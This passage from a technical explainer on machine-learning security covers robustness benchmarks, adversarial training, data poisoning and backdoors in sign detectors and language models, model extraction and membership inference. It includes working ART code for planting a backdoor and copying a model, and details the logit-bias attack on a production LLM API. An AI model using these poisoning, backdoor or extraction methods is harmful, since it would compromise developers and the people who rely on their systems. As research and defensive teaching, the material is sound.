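Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the absence of all five signs doesn't prove a defence is sound, though researchers had come to treat it as proof. They argue that some defences that add random noise to the network mask gradients without showing the usual signs.

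Black-box attackers can adapt too. A 2022 defence called AAA alters the confidence scores a service returns, but not the top label, to mislead attacks such as SimBA that rely on those scores. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks bypass AAA. An attack that uses only labels, such as HopSkipJump, should work without adapting, because AAA leaves the labels unchanged. Filters can also fail without much adaptation. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports that its black-box attack on small images succeeded 65.40% of the time despite JPEG compression, and 88.28% of the time despite a generative model meant to remove the perturbation.

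### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes time and skill, and two experts may get different results. AutoAttack, introduced in 2020, is the usual standardised test. It combines two versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, a search for the smallest successful change, and Square Attack, which needs no gradient and so can expose some gradient masking. A picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

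In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test a robust model on 50 CIFAR-10 images. An ordinary PGD attack left the model with an accuracy of 58%. In the AutoAttack run, the first attack changed 19 of the model's 46 correct answers and the second changed one more, leaving 26 correct, or 52%. The sample is small, but the result shows how a single PGD run can overstate robustness.

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests defended image classifiers with AutoAttack. To keep the tests reliable, Croce and colleagues admit only defences that generally have non-zero gradients, involve no randomness and don't solve an optimisation problem each time they process an image. They argue that AutoAttack can then estimate robustness accurately in most cases, without a custom attack. If someone finds a stronger attack, the leaderboard shows the lower figure as the "best known" accuracy.

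In April 2026, a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) led the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10. The figures below are from that month's leaderboard, with an attack budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
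| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |

MeanSparse is an addition to a trained network that removes small variations in its internal values. It appeared to set a record of 75.28% under AutoAttack, but the figure fell to 73.10% with BPDA, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse, so the apparent improvement came from the test. The same was true when its developers added it to another leading CIFAR-10 network (71.07% without MeanSparse, 68.94% with it) and on CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 labels, where RobustBench lists 42.66% without it and 42.25% with it.

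Four defences from 2019 and 2020, further down the CIFAR-10 list, have an accuracy of 1.35% or less under attack. Two of them appeared at leading conferences.

For ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the top RobustBench entry was 62.12% accurate under AutoAttack and 78.80% accurate without an attack. The attack budget was 4 levels, half the CIFAR-10 budget. This entry also uses MeanSparse, and *VanillaBench* relies only on AutoAttack, so the true accuracy under attack may be a few points lower. However, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claims to have substantially beaten earlier ImageNet records with a very large network and a web-scale image dataset, so the leaderboard may not include the best result.

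None of these figures applies directly to a street-scene detector such as DETR, because RobustBench ranks classifiers.

### Adversarial training

The leading networks all rely on adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues state it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average, over training pictures, of [ maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ]

PGD tries to solve the inner part. The outer part adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the resulting loss. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of pictures, then updates the parameters using the attacked versions with their correct labels. It has to recompute the attacks throughout training because the model keeps changing. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

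For the linear model, the inner problem can be solved exactly, and the answer is the same 1.5 drop in the score. A model with only ten weights, each 0.5, would lose just 0.03 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.15. Adversarial training therefore pushes a model towards a few strong clues and away from faint ones spread over many pixels. Some of those faint clues would have helped it label ordinary pictures, which is one reason robust models tend to be less accurate on them.

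Robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones even when nobody attacks them. Bunzel estimated this loss by comparing robust models with ordinary ones of the same design. On ImageNet, 30 robust models averaged 8.52 percentage points lower on unattacked pictures. On CIFAR-10, where he could match 41 models exactly, the gap was 7.92 points. These averages include early models, which do worse than newer ones. The mean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024, although the best ordinary model had reached 91.00%. The ImageNet comparison may understate the gap, because Bunzel used ordinary networks trained by the original recipes rather than the improved ones.

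More data and computing improve robustness, but only up to a point. The leading CIFAR-10 network trained on an additional 300 million synthetic pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to predict the limit of this approach, and found that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. They put human accuracy on the attacked pictures at around 90% too, and estimated that matching it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. The estimate extrapolates far beyond any network they could train, and a better training method would change it.

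### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training comes with no guarantee, since a stronger attack than PGD might still succeed. Randomised smoothing, which takes the model's most common answer over many noisy copies of a picture, does provide one. Suppose the noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the model chooses the winning label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that no change smaller than R in L2 distance can alter the result, where

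R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The proof works because a small change to the picture only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies around it. The original and shifted clouds mostly overlap, so the vote can't change much.

Take a 32-by-32 colour picture of a stop sign, with σ = 0.25. If the model labels 90% of noisy copies "stop" and the other 10% "yield", Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

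R = 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32

The picture has 3,072 values, so an L2 change of 0.32, the guaranteed radius, is about 1.5 brightness levels per value when spread evenly. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an L2 change of 1.74, more than five times that radius.

The defender can't know p_A exactly and has to estimate a lower limit from a sample. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the limit at 99.9% confidence is only 0.993, which caps the radius at about 0.62. Larger samples raise the cap slowly, and more noise raises it faster but forces the model to recognise noisier pictures. A car's camera would need this vote for every frame, which multiplies the computation for a system that has to respond quickly.

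Another way to prove robustness is to calculate upper and lower limits for every value inside the network under all permitted changes. One CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a provable accuracy of 32.24% against changes of up to 8 levels. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. But its accuracy on unattacked pictures is only 44.73%.

### Whether small changes are the right target

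Nearly all of this work assumes a small L∞ or L2 budget, but someone sticking a patch on a stop sign doesn't have to stay within one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* also notes that adversarial training against one threat model doesn't carry over to others. *Auto-ART* (2026) criticises testing under a single norm because this can hide a model's worst failures, and tests ten CIFAR-10 models under L∞, L2 and L1 (the total size of the changes).

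A deeper objection is that resistance to tiny changes doesn't make a network classify images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studied 21 robust ImageNet classifiers. If the objection holds, a network could do well on RobustBench and still sort pictures by features people would consider irrelevant.

Croce and colleagues defend the small-norm target by citing research in which robust networks helped with transfer learning (reusing a trained network on a new task), interpreting what a network has learned, security, and resisting kinds of change that weren't in the training. Small limits also make testing practical. If a change is too small to alter what a picture shows, the original label is still right, so nobody has to check thousands of attacked pictures by hand.

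That assumption is already doubtful at the standard CIFAR-10 budget. In a small study with human participants, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that the original label no longer fit about 10% of the attacked pictures. A model that scored 100% would therefore give some answers that people would reject. The problem should be less serious on ImageNet, where the budget is smaller and the pictures have far more detail, but the study didn't cover ImageNet.

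In Croce and colleagues' demonstration on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, an ordinary network had an accuracy of 74.4%, while three adversarially trained ones had 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Adversarial training does improve average accuracy across all the types of corruption in that test collection, which also includes noise and blur. But the average does not show the large loss in fog, so a carmaker would need to look at the results for each type separately.

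## Experiments that corrupt the training data

Unlike the attacks described so far, a poisoning attack changes the model's training, so the experimenter has to corrupt some data, train a model on it and then test that model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, divides poisoning attacks into three categories. Indiscriminate attacks make the model worse in general, while targeted attacks cause errors only on particular inputs, which the attacker chooses in advance and doesn't alter. The third category is backdoors.

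Indiscriminate poisoning can be as simple as giving pictures the wrong labels. *Hard Work Does Not Always Pay Off* (2024) tried this on DARTS, a method that designs neural networks automatically. With random wrong labels on 5–10% of the training pictures, DARTS produced networks that were less accurate on average than designs found by random search. Another attack, which kept the labels and optimised small changes to the pixels, did no better than random noise. A developer can notice a large drop in accuracy by testing the model on clean pictures, but the same test can miss a backdoor.

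### A backdoor in a sign detector

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted a backdoor in a detector of American traffic signs. Their training set had 8,612 pictures, with each sign boxed and labelled as a stop, speed-limit or warning sign.

1. Copy some of the training pictures that show a stop sign.
2. Paste a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto each sign.
3. Change the label of these signs from "stop" to "speed limit".
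4. Add the copies to the original pictures and train the detector.

They repeated this with a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as the trigger. The table gives percentages.

| | Ordinary detector | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" | n/a | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

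Gu and colleagues point out that the averages are close enough for the backdoored detectors to pass a validation test. But the averages hide a drop on speed-limit signs, which reached 12 percentage points with the bomb. A buyer who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious, but buyers who outsource training usually have no version without a backdoor to compare with.

A sticker could also confuse a detector that has no backdoor, so Gu and colleagues tested for this in a version of the attack that changed labels at random. The yellow square lowered the ordinary detector's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, and the backdoored detector's from 86.4% to 1.3%. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it. The backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, though this was a single photograph.

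The network can stay accurate on clean images because it learns the trigger as an extra feature. Suppose that, for a clean stop sign, the network's raw score for "stop" is 4 points higher than its score for "speed limit", and that it has learned to subtract 10 from that lead when it detects a yellow square. Adding the square changes the lead to −6, so the label changes. Gu and colleagues found something similar in their detector, where three groups of neurons in a late layer were active only when the trigger was present.

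The neurons that responded to the trigger still had some effect after retraining. Gu and colleagues simulated a customer who downloads the backdoored detector, keeps its early layers and retrains the final ones on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The resulting network was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network built from a detector without the backdoor. Multiplying the trigger neurons' input weights by 20 before passing on the detector lowered the backdoored network's accuracy to 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on signs with the trigger. After retraining, the backdoor reduced accuracy, which gives an attacker much less control than changing "stop" to "speed limit".

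### How much data the attacker has to poison

Gu and colleagues' attack worked on handwritten digits when poisoned pictures made up 10% of the training set. A higher share made the backdoor more reliable but increased errors on clean digits.

In *VillainNet*, Oygenblik, Vemulapalli and colleagues (2025) also poisoned 10% of the training pictures, this time of German traffic signs, as a baseline for a new attack. In the standard training set of 39,209 pictures, that is about 3,900. They added a square to these pictures, gave them all the same target label, and continued training an already trained network on the poisoned set.

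| | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean signs | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Triggered signs given the target label | 3.3% | 99.7% |

On the standard test set of 12,630 pictures, the half-point loss of accuracy would mean about 63 more mistakes. Adding the square to every picture would make the model assign the target label to about 12,200 more pictures.

### Poisoning without a wrong label

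Someone checking the training data by hand could catch the attacks above, because a stop sign labelled "speed limit" is plainly wrong. A clean-label attack avoids this. To plant a backdoor that turns stop signs into speed limits, the attacker can proceed as follows:

1. Choose training pictures that really show speed-limit signs.
2. Run PGD against a substitute network, so that the signs become hard for a network to recognise but people can still read them.
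3. Add the trigger to each picture and leave the label as "speed limit".
4. Once the victim has trained a model on the data, put the trigger on a stop sign.

Without the PGD step, the network could learn to label these pictures from the sign itself and might largely ignore the trigger. PGD weakens the sign's usual visual features, which makes the trigger more useful during training. However, the attacker can only use pictures from the target class. If 2,000 of 40,000 training pictures show speed-limit signs, poisoning a quarter of them affects only 1.25% of the training set.

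A targeted clean-label attack needs no trigger. One method, feature collision, starts with a photograph t that the attacker wants the model to misread and a genuine speed-limit picture b. The attacker looks for a picture x that minimises

‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where φ(x) is the list of values in one of the network's late layers. The first term brings x close to t inside the network, and the second keeps it looking like b. The constant β sets the balance. A person labels x "speed limit", correctly, and training on it pulls the region around t towards that label.

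The attack works best if the developer downloads a network and retrains only its final layer. If training also changes φ, x and t may move apart. The attack is also poorly suited to driving, because a car takes a new picture of a sign each time it passes. Cinà and colleagues warn that attacks built for particular test inputs aren't expected to work on others, even from the same class.

### Running a poisoning attack in ART

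ART covers all three goals. Its attacks on object detectors, known as BadDet, can make objects disappear, change their labels or create false ones.

| Goal | Attack in ART | Labels on the poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Lower overall accuracy | Poisoning of support vector machines, an older type of classifier | Wrong |
| Make a chosen input fail | Feature collision, gradient matching, bullseye polytope | Correct |
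| Plant a backdoor | BadNets-style backdoor | Wrong |
| Plant a backdoor | Clean-label backdoor, hidden trigger, Sleeper Agent | Correct |
| Plant a backdoor in a detector | BadDet | Altered labels or boxes |

The code below plants a BadNets-style backdoor in a classifier of German signs. Here, `clf` is an untrained `PyTorchClassifier` with the optimiser it needs for training.

```python
import numpy as np
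from art.attacks.poisoning import PoisoningAttackBackdoor
from art.attacks.poisoning.perturbations import add_pattern_bd

STOP, SPEED = 14, 1
attack = PoisoningAttackBackdoor(lambda p: add_pattern_bd(p, channels_first=True))
idx = np.random.choice(np.where(y_train == STOP)[0], 300, replace=False)
x_bad, y_bad = attack.poison(x_train[idx], y=np.full(300, SPEED))
clf.fit(np.concatenate([x_train, x_bad]),
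        np.concatenate([y_train, y_bad]), nb_epochs=20)

stops = x_test[y_test == STOP]
x_trig, _ = attack.poison(stops, y=np.full(len(stops), SPEED))
print((clf.predict(x_test).argmax(axis=1) == y_test).mean())
print((clf.predict(x_trig).argmax(axis=1) == SPEED).mean())
```

The `poison` call adds a small pattern of bright pixels to 300 stop signs and returns them with the label for a 30 km/h limit. `fit` trains the network on the original and poisoned pictures together. The last two lines print the accuracy on clean signs and the share of stop signs with the pattern that the network labels as a speed limit.

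In an evasion run, the experimenter attacks a finished model and can try a new perturbation budget in minutes. In a poisoning run, they have to train a new model whenever the share of poisoned data, the trigger or the random seed changes. They also need a control, a model trained on clean data and tested on the same triggered pictures, to separate the effect of the backdoor from errors the trigger pattern would cause without poisoning.

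### Finding the poisoned examples

ART's activation clustering looks for poisoned examples by comparing the trained network's internal activations. A stop sign relabelled as a speed-limit sign has the same label as a genuine speed-limit sign, but it produces different activations in the network.

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training picture through it and record the values in the last hidden layer.
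3. Take the pictures with one label and compress each list of values to about ten numbers.
4. Divide the pictures into two clusters, so that those with similar numbers are together.
5. Decide whether one of the clusters is poisoned, then repeat for the other labels.

The last step is the hardest, because the algorithm finds two clusters even in clean data. It may simply separate signs photographed by day from signs photographed at night. ART's default rule flags the smaller cluster, which goes wrong when poisoned pictures outnumber genuine ones. In the German-sign baseline above, about 3,900 pictures received the target label, while the most common sign in the standard training set has only 2,250 pictures. Even if the clustering separated them perfectly, the default rule would discard the genuine signs. (A tester who counted the labels would probably notice the problem first.)

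Spectral signatures use the same hidden-layer values but give each picture a score. For each label, the method finds the direction v in which the values vary most, and computes

score = ((φ(x) − average) · v)²

It then removes the highest-scoring pictures, usually one and a half times as many as the tester expects to be poisoned. Suppose 90 of 100 pictures are genuine and have a value of 0 in some direction, while the 10 poisoned ones have a value of 5. The average is 0.5, so the genuine pictures score 0.25 and the poisoned ones 20.25. Removing the top 15 eliminates all 10 poisoned pictures and five genuine ones.

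The method may fail if the poisoned share is small. In the example, the poison creates a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 5² = 2.25. If lighting creates a variance of 1 in another direction, the method correctly identifies the direction of the poison. With one poisoned picture in 100, the poison's variance is only 0.25, so the method identifies the direction of lighting instead and removes unusually dark or bright signs. The tester also has to guess the poisoned share. ART's default is 33%, so it removes about half of every class unless the tester changes the setting.

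Clean-label attacks are harder for both methods, because the poisoned pictures belong with the others in their class. Both methods also need the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have.

### How an attacker gets data into a training set

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who controls the whole training process. An attacker can also corrupt large training sets through the open web, which supplies much of their content. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two such attacks and examines whether they could work on ten popular datasets.

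One attack exploits datasets that consist of links rather than stored files. The curator checks a picture and publishes its address, but the picture there may have changed by the time a developer downloads it. An attacker who buys an expired domain can replace every picture the dataset links to on that domain. The other attack, frontrunning, targets sites such as Wikipedia that people copy at predictable times. The attacker edits a page just before the copy, and the edit enters the dataset even if a moderator reverses it minutes later. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate from the paper that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training set for language models.

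Both attacks have fairly simple remedies. A curator can publish a digital fingerprint of each file, so that the download program rejects any file that has changed. A site can randomise the order in which it copies pages, or wait long enough for moderators to reverse bad edits. The paper reported in 2023 that there was no known case of a real attack poisoning a web-scale dataset.

Earlier work on language models had measured poison as a share of the training data. For a large model, even 0.1% is an enormous amount of text. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough regardless of how much training data there was. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter.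 Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger word and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 such documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant noticeably damaged text. By the end of training, the trigger raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 500 in the others, so larger models were clearly no harder to poison.

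Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tests. In one, the trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished assistant, Llama 3.1 8B, to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The pretraining tests planted behaviour that does little damage, and ended before the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They didn't establish that 250 documents would be enough to make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety rules, or that the same number would work on models with far more than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training set, since someone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page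 longer.

Two papers from October 2026 examine what happens in later training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* planted a backdoor during pretraining that survived clean later training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. But the poison made up 0.1% of the training data. At that rate, the 260 billion tokens used for Souly and colleagues' largest model would include about 155,000 poisoned documents of the size they used, instead of 250. The paper also reports success over 32 attempts. If one success in 32 attempts counts as a success overall, a backdoor that works 5% of the time would score 81%.

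*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) inserted its backdoor later, in models trained to carry out software tasks. Further training on 5,000 clean examples cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 40% in a 7-billion-parameter model and to 49% in a 3-billion-parameter one. After a round of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, the rates were 44% and 55%. For a version of the attack designed to persist, the rates at the same stage were 81% and 74%. Clean training therefore weakens a backdoor, but developers can't rely on it to remove one.

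### Backdoors designed for vehicles

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents* (Chen et al., 2025) used the movements of other vehicles, rather than a sticker, as triggers for five driving agents that learn from recorded data. Chen et al. also trained the agents on similar movements that were not supposed to activate the backdoor, which made the backdoor more selective.

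VillainNet is an attack on SuperNets, which contain a huge number of subnetworks that share parameters. A car could use a slow, accurate subnetwork when driving slowly through a storm, and a faster, less accurate one in clear weather. Oygenblik and colleagues wanted a backdoor that works in only one subnetwork. Ordinary poisoning can't do this, because the shared parameters spread the backdoor to nearly all the subnetworks.

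VillainNet alters the training as well as the data. For each batch of pictures with the trigger, it does the following:

1. Run the target subnetwork and compute its loss for the attacker's label.
2. Run randomly chosen subnetworks on the same pictures and compute their loss for the correct label.
3. Multiply each of those losses by the subnetwork's distance from the target.
4. Add the target's loss, multiplied by a constant, and update the shared parameters to reduce the total.

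The distance can measure how much the two networks differ in computing cost or design, or it can be based on the parameters they share. Training pushes the most distant subnetworks hardest to ignore the trigger, so close ones can learn it more easily.

On German traffic signs, the target subnetworks gave the attacker's label to between 75.0% and 99.6% of the triggered pictures, and their accuracy on clean pictures was about 94–96%. The other subnetworks in the main comparison gave that label to at most 17% of the triggered pictures. On CIFAR-10, attacks sometimes also worked in subnetworks that weren't the target, in one case 72.3% of the time.

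Oygenblik and colleagues then sampled 1,000 subnetworks from each poisoned SuperNet and counted those with an unusually high attack success rate. They found between 4 and 67, depending on the target and the distance measure. They estimate that a defender would have to test 66 subnetworks on average to find one, whereas ordinary poisoning showed up in every subnetwork.

The estimate assumes that the defender picks subnetworks at random, but a carmaker could test the ones its cars actually use. According to the paper, these probably lie along the best trade-offs between speed and accuracy. A backdoored subnetwork outside that set would be hard to find, but the car would be unlikely to run it. However, the count used the attacker's own trigger, which a real defender wouldn't know, so testing each subnetwork could be harder than estimated.

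The attacker also needs to know how the car chooses between subnetworks, and has to either tamper with the training or supply the finished SuperNet. Georgia Tech's press release *Researchers Warn AI ‘Blind Spot’ Could Allow Attackers to Hijack Self-Driving Vehicles* says that VillainNet is almost certain to succeed once triggered and gives attackers control of the vehicle. The experiments tested only image classifiers, on pictures with a digitally added square. They didn't involve a car or driving simulator, and the storm was only an illustration.

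## Experiments that copy a model or expose its training data

An attacker with no access to the training data may still be able to query the finished model. The answers can be enough to copy the model (an extraction attack) or to learn something about its training records (an inference attack).

### Solving for the parameters

The simplest target is a logistic regression, the same kind of model as the stop sign classifier with 1,000 pixels. Suppose an online service has a model with two inputs and returns the probability

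p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)),  where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

The attacker doesn't know w₁, w₂ or b, but can turn each probability back into a score, because ln(p/(1 − p)) = s. Each query therefore gives one linear equation.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Probability returned | Score | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ + b = 2.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ + b = −0.5 |

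The solution is b = 0.5, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, and these values fully define the model. A model with d inputs has d weights and a constant, so copying it takes d + 1 queries, or 1,001 for the stop sign classifier.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied logistic regressions this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every test input. At Google's prices, an attack would have cost less than $0.10. The number of queries depends only on the number of input features, so a model trained on a huge dataset is no harder to copy than one trained on a small dataset.

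Neural networks also return probabilities that depend on their parameters, but the equations are not linear, so the attacker has to search for parameters that fit the answers. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small network with 2,225 parameters, and their copy matched 98.17% of its answers on test data after 1,112 queries and 99.96% after 11,125. They copied decision trees by using the confidence value to recognise which branch an input had reached, then changing one feature of the input at a time to find where the branches split. They also copied four models hosted by Amazon and BigML, using between 650 and 4,013 queries for each. They had trained these models in their own accounts, so the attacks did not harm any customers.

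### Training a substitute on the answers

For an image network with millions of parameters, an attacker usually settles for a substitute that behaves similarly:

1. Collect a large number of pictures, which don't need labels.
2. Send them to the target model and record its answers.
3. Train a new network to give the same answers.
4. Compare the two networks on pictures that neither has seen.

Copycat CNN, one of the best-known versions, needs only the top label for each picture, and the pictures can be unrelated to what the target model was built to classify. Knockoff Nets can use the full list of probabilities and can learn which kinds of picture are most useful to send. Probabilities help because an answer of 55% "stop" and 40% "yield" shows that the picture is near the model's boundary between the two signs, which the label "stop" alone doesn't show. AppSec Santa, a directory of security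 tools, lists both attacks among ART's features.

According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation, an extraction attack's `extract` method returns the copy as an ART classifier, so an experimenter can run PGD on it immediately. In the code below, `target` is the model under attack, `blank` is an untrained classifier and `x_street` contains the attacker's pictures.

```python
from art.attacks.extraction import KnockoffNets

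thief = KnockoffNets(target, nb_stolen=10000, nb_epochs=20,
                     batch_size_fit=64, batch_size_query=64,
                     use_probability=True)
stolen = thief.extract(x_street, thieved_classifier=blank)
print((stolen.predict(x_test).argmax(axis=1)
       == target.predict(x_test).argmax(axis=1)).mean())
```

The last line measures fidelity, the share of pictures on which the copy and the target agree. This differs from accuracy. If the target is 95% accurate and the copy 93%, they could agree on anywhere from 88% to 98% of the pictures, depending on how many mistakes they share. Fidelity matters more to someone who wants to attack the original than to someone who just wants a free sign classifier, who cares about accuracy.

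### Part of a production language model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered exact information about models that OpenAI sold through an API, an interface that lets programs send queries. They did this by solving for the models' last layer. The earlier layers of a language model turn a text into a list of h numbers, and the last layer multiplies that list by a matrix W to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Meta's LLaMA models, h is between 4,096 and 8,192, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

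Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns of W. If h were 2, the scores for a third prompt would be a weighted sum of the scores for the first two, however large the vocabulary. The attacker sends random prompts until each new list is a weighted sum of the earlier ones, and h is the number of lists collected before that happens. The same calculation recovers W, except that each recovered column is an unknown weighted sum of the true columns.

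OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. Adding a large bias B to four tokens pushed them into the top five alongside the usual winner, R. The attacker could then compute each one's original score z relative to R's:

zᵢ − z_R = log pᵢ − log p_R − B

Repeating this for the next four tokens, and so on through the vocabulary, gives the complete list of scores for one prompt.

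| Model | Hidden size h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the experiment and confirmed the sizes. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers below and no immediate practical use for the one they recovered. OpenAI and Google still changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The paper's suggested defences include removing the bias setting or refusing queries that combine it with log-probabilities. Refusing those queries makes the attack about ten times as expensive.

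### What an attacker gains from a copy

An attacker who copies a model can use it without paying the original's query fees, and AI laboratories allege that competitors have copied their language models for commercial use. A copy also makes evasion easier because the attacker can compute its gradients.

For the linear stop sign classifier, SimBA needed about 150 queries per picture. Extracting the classifier takes 1,001 queries, after which the attacker can calculate the smallest change that would fool it for any picture without querying it again. Extraction therefore takes fewer queries in total when the attacker has seven or more pictures. A copy of a large network is only approximate, so an attack that works on the copy may fail on the original.

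An attacker with a good copy of a car's sign detector could spend days optimising a printed patch on an ordinary computer, testing it for thousands of distances and lighting conditions, without a car. But the detector is harder to copy than an online service, because a driver may see only the speed limit shown on the dashboard, and showing the camera thousands of pictures takes a test bench. An attacker with that much access might do better to look for the model file in the car's computer.

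### Testing whether a record was in the training set

Membership inference is an attack that tries to determine whether a model's training data included a particular record. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, finding that a person's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tested the attack on models trained with Google's and Amazon's services, including one built from hospital discharge records, and found that such models could be vulnerable.

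The attack works because training lowers the loss on the training records. The simplest version calls a record a member if its loss is below some threshold. But an easy record has a low loss whether or not it was in the training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, corrected for this with the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA):

1. Train many shadow models (imitations of the target), half of them with the record and half without it.
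2. For each one, take its confidence p in the record's correct label and compute φ = ln(p/(1 − p)).
3. Fit one bell curve to the values from models trained with the record and another to the rest.
4. Query the target for its own φ and compute

Λ = (height of the "with" curve at φ) ÷ (height of the "without" curve at φ)

A large Λ is evidence that the record was in the training set. Suppose the target is 98.9% confident about an unusual X-ray, so φ = 4.5. Shadow models trained with this X-ray have an average φ of 4, and those trained without it average 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Then Λ = e³, or about 20. For an easy X-ray, the averages might be 5 with it and 4.5 without it, with the same standard deviation. The same 98.9% confidence then gives Λ = 0.88, which is weak evidence against membership.

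### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini, Chien and colleagues tested membership-inference attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The simple loss attack was right about 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. Among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time. The attack was good at recognising non-members, but identifying them rarely harms anyone.

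"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends reporting an attack's true-positive rate (the share of members it identifies) at a very low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly labels as members). At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the loss attack identified none of the members and LiRA identified 8.4%. LiRA's average accuracy was only 63.8%.

Suppose an attacker has the records of 1,000 patients who were in a training set and 10,000 who weren't.

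| Attack | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% true positives, 40% false positives | 600 | 4,000 | 13% |
| 8.4% true positives, 0.1% false positives | 84 | 10 | 89% |

The attack in the top row finds far more members, but its positive results are unreliable. The other attack misses most patients but identifies 84 of them as members with fair certainty. With a million non-members instead of 10,000, its false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 1,000 people, so even that rate can be too high.

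LiRA needs a lot of computation because it trains many shadow models, 256 in the CIFAR-10 test. A lighter version trains shadow models only on data that excludes the record, so the attacker can train them before knowing which record to test. Its true-positive rate was at most 20% lower at the same false-positive rate. A newer method may improve on such attacks. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a true-positive rate more than 25% better than that of strong baselines when false positives are rare.

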